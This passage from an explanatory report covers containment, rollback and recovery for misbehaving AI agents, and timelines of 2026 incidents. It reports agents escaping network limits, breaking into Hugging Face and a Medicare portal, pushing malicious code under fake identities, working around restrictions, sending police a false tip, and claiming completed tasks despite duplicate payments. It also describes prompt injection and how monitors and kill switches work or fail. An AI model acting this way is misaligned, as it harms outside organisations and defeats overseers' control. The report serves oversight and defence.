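| Recover | Confirm that monitors, logging, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting |
| Report | Meet legal duties; share details with NIST and the NSA; inform the public early where appropriate |

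The agencies also want shutdown policies for when a monitor fails or somebody tampers with it. Shutdown is stricter than Copilot Studio's fail-open default, and suits a laboratory testing a dangerous model better than a company answering customers' questions.

The definition of a control incident leaves out the invoice agent's main danger, prompt injection. If an agent follows hidden text in an email, the definition treats the action as instructed by the attacker, so it doesn't count as a control incident. The chief operating officer of the security firm Mitiga criticises this exclusion in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, and also objects that the recommended monitoring covers the model, the program around it, the host and the network, but not the accounts and tokens through which a deployed agent acts.

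Mitiga sells security services, but both points are fair. The BeyondTrust analysis adds that investigators often can't tell at first why an agent acted. A company should therefore contain the agent the same way whatever the cause, and classify the incident afterwards.

The same TechRadar article criticises the document for neglecting the outside organisations that agents harm. The document does recommend notifying everyone affected, according to *США разработали протокол на случай выхода ИИ-агентов из-под контроля* (2026), but notification comes after the damage has occurred.

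### OpenAI's 35-second halt

OpenAI has built a central way to stop its own research jobs, after one failed to stop automatically. In September 2026, one of its research models found a gap in the internet restrictions around its training environment and reached an outside chatbot. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that a monitor detected this and a person acknowledged the alert. The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff were unsure whether it was supposed to. Someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later.

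The new system is called Control Room. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains how it works:

1. A researcher starts a job, and the job's code gets a unique identifier from Control Room.
2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends the identifier to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
3. The engine checks with Control Room that the job may continue.
4. To stop the job, a monitoring system sends Control Room a termination request with the identifier.
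5. Control Room marks the job as terminated, and the engine refuses its later requests.

The halt takes up to 35 seconds because of a cache, which presumably lets the engine reuse a recent approval instead of checking with Control Room every time. OpenAI is working to eliminate the delay. If Control Room goes down, the system fails closed.

Putting the check at the engine is a good choice because the engine has far fewer paths to protect than research code, which changes constantly and differs from team to team. A job that has gone wrong also may not obey an instruction to shut down. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the research process may keep running but gets no more output from the model. A harmful script that is already running could therefore finish.

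An agent that makes a tool call every ten seconds would make about 900 in two and a half hours, but only three or four in 35 seconds. However, the 35 seconds start when Control Room receives the instruction. In September, much of the delay came before that, while people were deciding whether to stop the run. Control Room removes that delay only if a monitor can give the instruction without waiting for a person. CIOL adds that OpenAI hasn't published how often it has used Control Room or how many halts were false alarms.

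Control Room covers OpenAI's research systems. The company says it already had other ways to take down models that serve customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes further safeguards around research, including training without live internet access and teams of models that continually try to break out of containment.

### The case for speed and the cost of mistakes

The main argument for automatic containment is that people are too slow. Microsoft (2026) compares a phishing campaign from a year ago, which took about fourteen days, with a similar recent one, which took 85 minutes and grew from 10 targeted users to 3,000. These were attacks on people, so they show how fast attackers work rather than how fast agents fail. But participants in a NIST workshop had the same worry about agents, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. OpenAI expects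 models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models.

False alarms are the most measurable cost. Let p be the chance that an alert is right, H the harm that would happen before a person could respond, and C the cost of containing a healthy agent. Acting automatically is worthwhile when the expected benefit is larger than the expected cost:

pH > (1 − p)C, which means p > C / (H + C)

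Suppose the invoice agent could lose the company €50,000 before an analyst responded, and each measure below would prevent the whole loss:

| Automatic response | Cost if the alert is false | Alert must be right at least |
|---|---|---|
| Hold one payment | €20 | 0.04 per cent of the time |
| Block all changes for an hour | €500 | 1 per cent of the time |
| Stop the agent for a day | €20,000 | 29 per cent of the time |

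With the detector from earlier, about one alert in a hundred is right. That rate is easily high enough to justify holding a payment, roughly break-even for blocking changes, and far too low to justify a day's shutdown. The answer also depends on staffing. If an analyst can respond within a minute, H is small and automation gains little, so a company might allow stronger automatic measures at night, when analysts are slower to respond, than during the day.

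An attacker may also want the agent to stop. Anybody can write to the invoice mailbox, so if every detected injection attempt stopped the agent, a blackmailer could shut it down each morning by emailing an obvious one. It would be better to quarantine the email and leave the agent running. The company can reserve stronger measures for when the agent attempts something forbidden, which is harder for an outsider to cause.

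Like any judge model, the guarding agent can make mistakes, such as accepting a false claim in an email that the finance director has approved a new bank account. It also needs powerful permissions, and could use them to disable the wrong accounts quickly. Forrester's *Microsoft’s Project Perception Announcement And How To Implement It Right* recommends separate, minimal permissions for each defending agent, so that none takes irreversible actions. A company could also let the guarding agent tighten restrictions but require a person to loosen them. A misled agent could then interrupt work but couldn't give an attacker access.

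### Which responses can run without a person?

Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* offers three criteria for deciding how much real-time monitoring an agent needs. Stakes are how serious a failure's consequences could be, reversibility is how easily someone can correct the failure, and affordances are what the agent's design lets it do, such as choosing its own tools or keeping memories between sessions.

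The same criteria are useful for judging the responses, because containment is also an action that can go wrong. The first two give a fairly clear division:

| Response | If it is a mistake | Can it run without a person? |
|---|---|---|
| Hold a payment or an outgoing email | A short delay | Yes |
| Block writing or remove one permission | Work piles up; staff can restore access | Yes, with an alert to the team |
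| Revoke the agent's own credentials | Tasks fail until staff issue new ones | Yes, if no other program uses them |
| Pause the agent | All its work waits | Usually, but not if the work is urgent |
| Stop the agent | Tasks end partway and evidence may disappear | Only if serious harm is under way |
| Isolate the machine | Other programs on it lose their connections | On a single-use machine, but not a shared server |
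| Delete the agent or its data | Nobody may be able to restore them | No |

Urgent work is the main exception to an automatic pause. When an agent is restoring servers after a failure, either pausing it or letting it run could do serious harm, so a person should decide unless the agent is clearly making the damage worse.

How strong a response has to be depends on what the agent can do. An invoice agent with two fixed tools can't do much once it loses write permission. A coding agent that can run any command may find another way to the same result, so the company would have to cut its network access or stop it. Pausing is less useful for an agent with lasting memory. If an attacker's note is still in memory when somebody resumes the agent, the agent may repeat the same action. The team should copy the memory for investigators and then remove the note before resuming the agent.

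## Can an agent system undo the damage and carry on by itself?

Pausing the invoice agent stops it from entering more false bank details, but three suppliers' records still contain the fraudster's account number. Somebody has to restore the right numbers, recover any payments and get the agent working again. A self-healing control would do all of this and check the result without waiting for a person.

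### The loop behind self-healing

In the early 2000s, researchers in autonomic computing already wanted computer systems to manage themselves. Their best-known design is a control loop called MAPE-K, short for monitor, analyse, plan, execute and knowledge. The software collects data about a system, works out whether something is wrong, chooses a response and carries it out. All four steps draw on shared knowledge, such as policies and past events. The loop repeats, so the next round of monitoring shows whether the response worked.

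Today's monitoring products perform only part of this loop:

| Step | In the invoice fraud | Who usually does it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Record every change of bank account | Software |
| Analyse | Find that two suppliers share an account | Software raises an alert; analysts or triage agents investigate |
| Plan | Choose which records to restore and which payments to recover | People |
| Execute | Block the agent, restore the records, ask the bank for the money | Software can block; people do the rest |
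| Knowledge | Policies, the agent inventory and the audit trail | Software stores it; people write the policies |

Microsoft's products follow this pattern. None of its finished Perception agents is meant to repair business data, so a person would have to restore a supplier's old account number.

### Retry, rollback and compensation

A retry repeats an action that appeared to fail. It suits temporary faults, such as a busy server, but does harm if the action had succeeded. Rollback restores an earlier saved state, such as the previous version of a supplier's record. Compensation is a new action that offsets one that can't be undone. For example, a refund returns a customer's money, but the customer was still without it for a few days.

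Databases can often group several changes into a transaction, which either makes all of them or none. This rarely works when the steps run in different companies' systems. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed an alternative in 1987, the saga, which splits a job into steps and gives each one a compensating action. If a step fails, the program compensates for the completed steps in reverse order. A saga for one invoice might look like this:

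| Step | Action | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reserve €3,200 in the budget | Release the money |
| 2 | Mark the invoice as approved | Withdraw the approval |
| 3 | Pay the supplier | Ask for a refund |
| 4 | Email a confirmation | Send a correction |

If the bank rejects the payment in step 3, the program withdraws the approval and then releases the money. If only the confirmation email fails, the program should keep trying to send it rather than reverse a correct payment. It helps to put the steps that are hardest to reverse near the end, when less can still go wrong.

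*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that compensation can also fail. The supplier might refuse the refund, for example. The paper describes a system, Cordon, that avoids some of this trouble by holding an agent's outgoing actions in an outbox and checking them together before releasing any.

### A payment that times out

Suppose the invoice agent asks the bank to pay €3,200 and gets no answer within 30 seconds. The request may have got lost on the way. The bank may have paid, with only its reply getting lost. Or the bank may still be working on the request. All three look the same to the agent, and the number of payments depends on what it does next:

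| What happened | Retry at once | Query the bank, and retry if it lists no payment | Retry with the same idempotency key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request lost | One payment | One payment | One payment |
| Bank paid, reply lost | Two payments | One payment | One payment |
| Request still in progress | Two payments | Two payments | One payment |

An idempotency key is a unique code attached to a request. The bank carries out a request with a given key at most once, and if the same key arrives again, it returns the original result. The program around the model should create the key, save it before sending the request and reuse it for every retry. Calculating the key from the request's text is less safe, because the model may word the retry slightly differently, which would produce a different key.

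Asking the bank whether a payment went through is better than retrying blindly, but it fails if the payment is still in progress. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that checking can't solve this unless the agent knows how long a request can take. An agent that always completes a lost payment must retry at some point, say after ten minutes. If the original request takes longer than that, the agent sees the same thing during those ten minutes as it would if the request were lost, so it retries and the supplier gets two payments.

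An agent can reliably check whether a payment went through if it knows the longest the bank can take to process and list it. For example, if the bank guarantees to pay or reject within 60 seconds and to update its payment list within another 30, the agent can wait 90 seconds and then check the list. Few services publish such a limit, according to Li.

Li measured how agents cope in a simulation of six services, including billing, email and a database. The study covered 12 kinds of fault, nine recent models and 25,930 runs, and compared each run with a full record of the actions that took effect. The instructions told the agents to do everything exactly once. These are the duplicate rates for the most capable models:

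| Fault | Runs with a duplicate action |
|---|---|
| Action done, reply lost | 0.5 per cent |
| Request still in progress | 56 per cent |
| Network delivered the request twice | 74 per cent |

When a reply is lost, better models are less likely to repeat the action, which weaker models did in 18 per cent of runs. Better models can't do much about the other two faults. For example, when the network delivers a request twice, even an agent that never retries can pay twice.

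Letting agents attach a key to every action that changes something cut the duplicate rate from 28 to 4 per cent, with no other change. Agents used the keys in 98 per cent of runs. The remaining duplicates occurred when agents left the key off their first attempt or changed it when they retried. When a separate program attached the keys, 99 per cent of runs completed every action exactly once. Network software that retried actions without involving the agent lowered the share of such runs from 72 to 50 per cent.

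Waiting was a poor substitute for using keys. In one set of tests, delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours and were distributed so that about 13 per cent of requests would still be unfinished after an hour.

In 90 per cent of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task. So a company has to compare its payments with the bank's own list, whatever the agent reports. If its bank doesn't accept keys, the agent should hold a payment with an unclear outcome and ask a person to find out what happened.

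### What nobody can take back

The right remedy depends on the action, and most remedies leave something behind:

| Action | Possible remedy | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a file in the agent's workspace | Restore a saved copy | Usually nothing |
| Change a database record | Restore the old value | Payments made with the false value |
| Open a ticket or book a meeting | Cancel it | Messages that people have already acted on |
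| Pay a genuine supplier twice | Ask for a refund | Delay and fees |
| Pay a fraudster | Ask the bank to recover the money | The whole loss |
| Delete data | Restore a backup | Changes since the backup, or everything if the agent deleted the backup too |
| Send an email | Send a correction | The recipient has read the original |
| Leak a password | Replace it | Anything a thief did with it first |
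| Leak a confidential file | None | A copy outside the company's control |

Leaked data is the clearest case where self-healing is impossible. A company can make a stolen password useless by changing it, but it can't do the same for a customer's medical history. The only effective control for data like this is to stop it from leaving the company's systems.

Some actions are also safer to repeat than others. Setting a supplier's status to "paid" twice has the same effect as setting it once, so an automatic retry is fairly safe. Creating a ticket twice produces two tickets, so a retry needs a key that identifies it as a repeat of the same request.

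### Restoring the agent along with its files

A coding agent that damages a project has to restore both the project's files, which contain the damage, and its own context (the text that the model receives), which contains the reasoning that led to the damage.

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves a checkpoint of the agent's files and context each time the model makes a decision. If the agent gets stuck, it chooses an earlier checkpoint and writes a note on what it tried and why that failed. The system restores that checkpoint, adds the note, and lets the agent continue.

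The researchers tested this on 82 long engineering tasks adapted from existing benchmarks. After each attempt, the test program reported the first unmet requirement to the agent. With GPT-5.4, a model from earlier in 2026, success rose from 62.2 to 87.8 per cent. The researchers also took 50 runs that had failed repeatedly and continued each one in two ways. When the agent carried on from the failed state, 8 per cent succeeded, compared with 30 per cent when it was allowed to rewind.

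The gain was much smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of command-line tasks, where success rose from 78.7 to 83.1 per cent. This smaller gain is probably a better guide to ordinary work, because many of the 82 tasks involve operations that the tools can't reverse, which favours a system that can rewind.

Restoring only part of the state can be worse than restoring nothing. When the researchers rewound the context but left the files alone, success fell to 43.9 per cent, well below the rate for agents that never rewound. The agent was then working from a history that no longer matched its files. Leaving out the notes also lowered success, to 51.2 per cent.

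AgentRewind restores only the files in the agent's workspace, so it can't undo a network request or a change in an outside service. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tries to undo some of those changes as well. In its example, an agent cleans up a remote database and writes a local report on what it changed. If a rollback restores only the local files, the report disappears but the database changes remain.

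Planarian takes snapshots of local files and running programs, and passes the agent's remote requests through a proxy. Before a database change, the proxy saves the original values. A rollback restores the local snapshot and writes the old values back to the database. In system and database administration tasks, Planarian added 1 to 3 per cent to completion time, which is little enough to leave it on. But somebody has to supply a compensating action for each kind of remote change.

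### Restored agents that pay again

Rollback can cause the same double payment as a blind retry. Suppose the system saves a checkpoint at 09:00, the agent pays an invoice at 09:10, and at 09:20 it gets stuck and rewinds to 09:00. The money has gone, but the restored context has no record of the payment, so the agent may reasonably conclude that the invoice is still due.

Wang and colleagues cite security research that demonstrated such double payments in current agent frameworks. Their own study can't show how common the problem is, because no run in their sample changed an outside system.

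An idempotency key prevents the second payment only if the key survives the rollback. If the agent keeps its keys in its context, restoring the context erases them. The agent then creates a new key, so the bank treats the request as a new payment. The company should store the keys, and a list of completed outside actions, somewhere the rollback doesn't touch. When the restored agent proposes the payment again, the program can find the invoice number in the list and return the earlier result.

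### How often automatic repair succeeds

Babu and Agrawal (2026), in *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, built a version of the autonomic loop for agents. It detects a failure, classifies the likely cause, chooses a matching remedy and verifies the result. It might retry after a timeout, correct a badly formed tool call, or fetch newer documents if the agent's information is out of date. If it uses up its budget of attempts, the system stops or hands the task to a person.

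They tested it on 100 synthetic tasks with deliberate faults such as timeouts, incomplete responses and contradictory documents. A separate test used higher fault rates and allowed only one recovery attempt:

| Method | Success in the main test | Success with one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequence, no recovery | 70.1 per cent | Not tested |
| Retry only | 94.5 per cent | 85.3 per cent |
| Plan again from the start | 93.8 per cent | 88.2 per cent |
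| Self-healing | 98.8 per cent | 94.0 per cent |

Choosing the right remedy seems to matter. Without the classifier, success on tasks with faults fell from 99.3 to 95.7 per cent.

Verification mattered most when a tool returned a wrong but plausible answer. Methods without a verifier passed on such errors in 13 to 18 per cent of cases, and the full system passed on none. However, the verifier checked answers against the test's success criteria. A company processing a new invoice has no such criteria to check against, so its verifier would miss some errors.

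The main test also simulated the model's behaviour. In a small trial with a live model and 15 tasks, all three recovery methods completed every task, so the trial couldn't show that self-healing was better. Babu and Agrawal leave purchases, notifications and other actions with lasting effects to future work.

Dubey tested repair with live models. When one of the simple checks described earlier, such as recomputing a total, found an error, the system rolled the run back to the last step where the agent had gathered facts. It then ran the rest again with different kinds of help. The results cover 55 runs with wrong answers, each repeated three times:

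| Help after the rollback | Wrong runs corrected |
|---|---|
| None | 16 per cent |
| A general instruction to check the work | 36 per cent |
| The name of the failed check | 45 per cent |
| The failed check and the values it found | 36 per cent |
| An instruction to use the calculator | 28 per cent |

Retrying without any help accounts for 16 percentage points of each result. Telling the agent which check had failed was the only kind of help that clearly did better than a plain retry, after correcting for the number of options tested. Across 120 runs, it raised overall success from 52 to 73 per cent and broke no correct runs, because the checks had raised no false alarms. Less precise checks would send some correct runs back for repair, and the second attempt might break them.

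Retrying didn't help when the tool was broken, because the agent got the same bad result. In these cases Dubey's system escalated the problem. It stopped endless loops after 10 steps instead of 30, which at least saved time and money.

Results from existing agents are less encouraging. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs from systems in which several agents work together. In 68 runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but an agent acted on that evidence in only seven of those. Agents responded to a problem in 34 runs, but only four of these responses removed part of the error and none removed all of it. Typically, the agents made a new plan that changed their next action but kept the false belief that had led to the previous one.

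Restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a rule about when to stop, so a restored agent would probably have made the same mistake again. The sample contains only failed runs, so it leaves out every task that a repair saved. The exact counts are also uncertain because a language model annotated the runs, but the study still explains why restoring a good checkpoint often isn't enough.

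### When to leave the agent alone

Agents also correct many of their own mistakes. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, examined 1,403 errors in 1,259 recorded runs of agents that used desktop programs and websites. The agents recovered from 725 of the errors without help. They recovered from 54.8 per cent of errors in desktop tasks and 32.8 per cent in web tasks. Half of the recoveries took at most two steps in desktop tasks or three in web tasks, though the slowest took 78.

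On the same kind of desktop task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 45.6 per cent of its errors and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 65.9 per cent. Both models are now old, and current ones may well do better.

Judging by these figures, a system shouldn't intervene at every error. If it intervened immediately on 100 desktop errors, about 55 of those interventions would be unnecessary because the errors would have resolved themselves. If it waited two steps, roughly 27 errors would already have resolved, and it would intervene 73 times, 28 of them unnecessarily.

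Duan and colleagues also trained a system to predict, at the moment of an error, whether the agent would recover. It identified 59 to 75 per cent of the lasting errors, depending on the model, and about three in ten of its warnings were wrong. It did better than the alternatives they tested, but it is not accurate enough to decide alone whether to let a payment go through.

Nobody intervened in any of these runs, so the study doesn't measure how much harm early interruption does. But Wang and colleagues cite other work in which the same intervention rescued some runs and disrupted others.

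Waiting for an agent to correct itself makes sense only while its next steps are reversible. A system can allow a few steps for this when the agent has typed into the wrong field, but not when it is about to pay an invoice, because the money may leave during those steps. The system could also let the agent keep reading and planning but hold any payment or outgoing email.

### How quickly, and with how much lost?

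Companies already set two targets for recovering from computer failures. The recovery-time objective is the longest a service may be out of action. The recovery-point objective is how much recent work, measured in time, the company can accept losing. A company that backs up its database every hour could lose up to an hour of work.

Agents work so quickly that restoring an hourly snapshot can erase a lot of work. An agent that makes forty changes a minute could lose 2,400 changes with hourly snapshots, but only 40 with a snapshot every minute.

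Restoring everything is often the wrong choice anyway. In the invoice fraud, two days passed before the supplier complained. If the agent updates about 600 records a month, restoring the whole database to its state before the fraud would erase around 40 of the agent's updates, nearly all of them legitimate, along with everything staff had entered in the meantime. It would be better to reverse only the changes to the three account numbers, but the company needs the old value of each field to do that.

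The repair might take minutes, but it could not start until somebody had found the problem, so faster rollback would have made little difference to the total time.

The experiments do little to help a company set either target. Babu and Agrawal and Dubey count the tasks they recovered and the extra calls this took, but they don't measure how much valid business data a recovery would destroy. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works relevant to agents that keep information between tasks, reports that research concentrates more on storing and retrieving that information than on correcting or recovering it, and that rollback is the rarest capability.

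### Recovering after an attack

The experiments above test recovery from faults and mistakes, not from an attacker who wants the recovery to fail, so their success rates don't apply to the invoice fraud.

After an ordinary fault, an agent can usually restart from the newest checkpoint before the first error, but after an attack that checkpoint may already contain the attacker's text. Ding and colleagues explain that malicious text saved in an agent's memory can take effect long after the attacker has gone. In the invoice fraud, the attacker's first email arrived at 08:52 and the first false change came at 09:14. A checkpoint from 09:00 looks clean because it predates the false change, but it may contain the email. Only the investigators' timeline shows that the company needs a checkpoint from before 08:52.

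The notes that AgentRewind carries forward from a failed attempt are useful after a mistake, but after an attack they could also bring the attacker's instructions into the restored context.

The repair also needs a source of correct information. If a repair agent took the supplier's bank details from the latest invoice, it would restore the fraudster's account number, ending in 4417. It should use the previous version of the database record. A verifier that read the same invoice would approve the wrong repair, so the final check has to rely on something the attacker couldn't edit.

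Rolling an agent back to an earlier state can restore permissions it should no longer have, according to research cited by Wang and colleagues. Before the restored agent starts work, a company should check the agent's permissions against current policy and issue new credentials.

Software can still do much of the preparation. For the invoice agent, it could list the three affected records, retrieve the old account numbers and hold all payments to those suppliers within seconds. A person should then confirm the account numbers with each supplier by phone and approve the changes.

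## How quickly are misbehaving agents noticed and stopped in practice?

In the hypothetical invoice fraud, repairs could not begin until a supplier complained two days later. In several real incidents in 2026, it took weeks for anyone to notice what an agent had done. The organisations involved have published enough dates to measure separately how long it took to notice the agent's action, stop the agent and tell those affected.

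### Five incidents and their dates

All five incidents happened during tests that AI companies or a government institute were running.

| Incident | First known action | Who or what noticed | Containment | Notice to those affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents in a UK government test target an open-source project | 25 July | The institute's general security monitoring, 28 July | 28 July, within an hour of the alert | Before the institute published its report |
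| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 9 July; inside Hugging Face from 11 July | Hugging Face's anomaly detection, by 13 July; OpenAI's security monitoring, 19 July | Hugging Face cut access on 13 July; OpenAI began ending the test runs on 19 July | 20 July |
| OpenAI agent breaks into an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI's review of old runs, by 12 August | No intervention reported | 10 September |
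| Claude models enter three organisations' systems | April | Anthropic's review of transcripts, from 23 July | Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July | After the review |
| Claude model sends police a false murder tip | 18 July | Anthropic, 28 September | Anthropic ended the test process after finding the tip | 7 October |

Most of these dates come from the organisations' own reports. The Medicare dates come largely from documents tabled in the Australian parliament, and Philadelphia's police department supplied several of the dates for the false tip.

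### An hour to stop, three days to notice

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had the fastest response. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a security challenge with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to push for its approval.

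On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended every run and isolated the machines.

But the unsanctioned actions had begun on 25 July, so they went unnoticed for up to three days. General security monitoring picked up the network traffic after the fact, and AISI had no monitoring designed to follow the test as it ran. AISI thinks such monitoring could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner, and is now introducing it. Infosecurity Magazine is less critical than AISI and presents the case as an example of how valuable monitoring is.

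Until then, people outside AISI limited the damage. A maintainer of the software project refused the malicious code, and a member of the public was suspicious of it and opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

### The warnings before Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI agents looking for answers to a security test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report lists several earlier signs of trouble:

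| Date | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | Leaders of the July response remain unaware of how significant this is |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert about unusual activity on the research network | On-call staff trace it to the test and advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | Monitoring raises an alert after an internal server fails | OpenAI takes the server offline, revokes credentials and fixes weaknesses |
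| 7 July | None | Security tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | None until 19 July |

The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems, but stopping the run that day might not have prevented the break-in. OpenAI did act on the alert of 5 July, yet agents regained internet access a day after the tests resumed. The responders had fixed the weaknesses they knew about without understanding how persistent the agents were or how much they were cooperating.

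OpenAI's discovery was partly luck. The alert on 19 July concerned agents' actions inside OpenAI's own systems, which had played no part in the intrusion at Hugging Face. Hugging Face had announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI had contacted it the next day as an ordinary customer to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI did not connect the alert to the intrusion until 20 July, after it found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files.

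Hugging Face was the first to notice the agents, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits its anomaly detection, in which a language model helps separate real signals from routine noise. The agents entered on a Saturday and, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, spent about two and a half days inside the company's systems before it cut their access on Monday 13 July. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that weekend cover was part of the problem.

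The campaign lasted about four and a half days and involved about 17,600 actions, or roughly 160 an hour. Fortune (2026) reports that most of them failed. Repeated failures are often easier to detect than one successful action, because an attacker still searching for a way in makes many odd requests.

Safety filters also unexpectedly delayed Hugging Face's investigation. When it tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the providers' filters blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on its own machines, and the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. It advises other companies to have such a model ready before an incident.

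OpenAI needed much longer than AISI to stop everything. It began ending test runs on 19 July and reported that it had shut down all work with that family of models by 23 July. It then found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July, ten days after the alert. OpenAI's newer halt system, described earlier, is meant to make shutdowns much faster.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This monitoring uses a model to read the agents' written reasoning as well as their actions. However, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company improved its monitors on this kind of behaviour with hindsight, and catching a known incident is a fairly easy test. The alert of 27 June also shows that an earlier warning doesn't necessarily mean the agents are stopped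 earlier.

### Found by looking back

Three of the five incidents were discovered long after they happened. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, and retrieved non-public files. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, during a review of billions of past runs, and on 10 September it emailed an address Services Australia keeps for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public.

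OpenAI attributed the delay between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that staff checked the inbox that received OpenAI's email only once a day and that it attracted hoaxes. The email sat there for nearly 36 hours. Services Australia confirmed the weakness on 15 September, 89 days after the agent had used it, and the prime minister's office heard about the incident four days later.

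Late notice can delay repairs, because an affected organisation can't fix a weakness it doesn't know about. OpenAI could have stopped its agent, but only Services Australia could repair the portal.

The false police tip was less serious, but it went unnoticed for longer. Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On one page, it filled in a form claiming to have information about an unsolved murder. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the police website's system flagged the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. This prevented harm, but it didn't alert anyone that an AI agent had written the tip.

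Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports that Anthropic found the false tip on 28 September, ended the testing process and added a validation step for future tests. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

*Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reports that most of the cases Anthropic disclosed that month involved what the company calls persistence, in which the model works around a restriction instead of stopping. The police tip seems different because the model's instructions didn't rule out submitting forms, though they forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data and making purchases. A monitor that checked only for those four actions would probably have let the tip through.

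Anthropic had also missed earlier incidents in its cybersecurity tests, although the evidence was in its own records. It began reviewing transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI went public about Hugging Face, and stopped all such tests the same day. The oldest incidents it found dated from April, about three months earlier. The search eventually covered 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

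### Seventy days to disclosure

Manifold Security, which sells security for AI agents, keeps a ledger of publicly reported incidents in which agents took harmful actions their operators didn't intend. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that, as of 30 October 2026, the ledger contained 59 incidents that took place between July 2025 and September 2026. The median time from the first action to disclosure was 70 days.

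That is different from the time it took to notice. A company that detects an incident within a minute may still spend weeks investigating it, fixing the weakness and warning others before it publishes anything. Even the time until a company privately notifies those affected can divide in very different ways:

| Incident | From action to the operator's detection | From detection to notification | Total |
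|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 10 days | 1 day | 11 days |
| False police tip | 72 days | 9 days | 81 days |
| Medicare portal | At most 55 days | At least 29 days | 84 days |

The last two totals are almost the same, but OpenAI detected the Medicare breach sooner than Anthropic detected the false police tip, and then took longer to tell anyone. Better monitoring would have helped most with the police tip. In the Medicare case, OpenAI also needed a faster way to check its findings and a direct contact in the Australian government.

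Operators probably noticed incidents sooner than the 70-day median suggests, because that figure also includes the time between noticing and disclosure. The true median time to disclosure is probably longer than 70 days, because the ledger omits incidents that nobody has disclosed yet. For example, an incident from 1 September could appear in the October figures only if somebody disclosed it within 59 days.

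Outsiders often can't tell which delay was responsible. Manifold found that companies fully disclosed the root cause of only 24 per cent of the incidents, and the exact model and version in only 12 per cent. Hal Lonas, chief technology officer of the identity-checking company Trulioo, told IT Brew that 70 days is too long, but that the right interval depends on the incident and how long the weaknesses take to fix.

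### What companies say about themselves

These incidents reveal little about how an ordinary company would cope. The main evidence on that comes from surveys:

| Survey | Finding | Who is behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance | 11 per cent automatically block actions outside an agent's scope | An industry association whose surveys security companies often sponsor |
| Cequence | 32.2 per cent detect and contain a misbehaving agent within minutes by automated means | A company that sells security for AI agents and the interfaces they use |
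| Kiteworks | 60 per cent of 225 respondents cannot quickly terminate a misbehaving agent | A company that sells software for controlling sensitive data |

The first two figures can both be true, because a company may be able to contain an agent within minutes but unable to block the action that did the damage. Neither figure measures the share of agents under such control, since a company with three agents may count as much as one with 3,000.

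The Kiteworks figure has a margin of error of about 6.4 percentage points either way from chance alone. That assumes a random sample of companies, which surveys by security suppliers seldom have. The word "quickly" is also vague. At the combined rate of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, a response after five minutes would come after about 14 actions, and one after a day would come after about 3,900.

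Respondents can also be wrong about their own controls. The day before OpenAI's automatic stop failed in September 2026, someone there might sincerely have answered that the company could stop such a run at once. A company that has never practiced stopping an agent can't be sure how long it would take.

A security supplier benefits from a survey that makes companies look unprepared, and may choose questions that produce that result. But overconfident respondents make companies look better prepared than they are.

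### What survives the doubts

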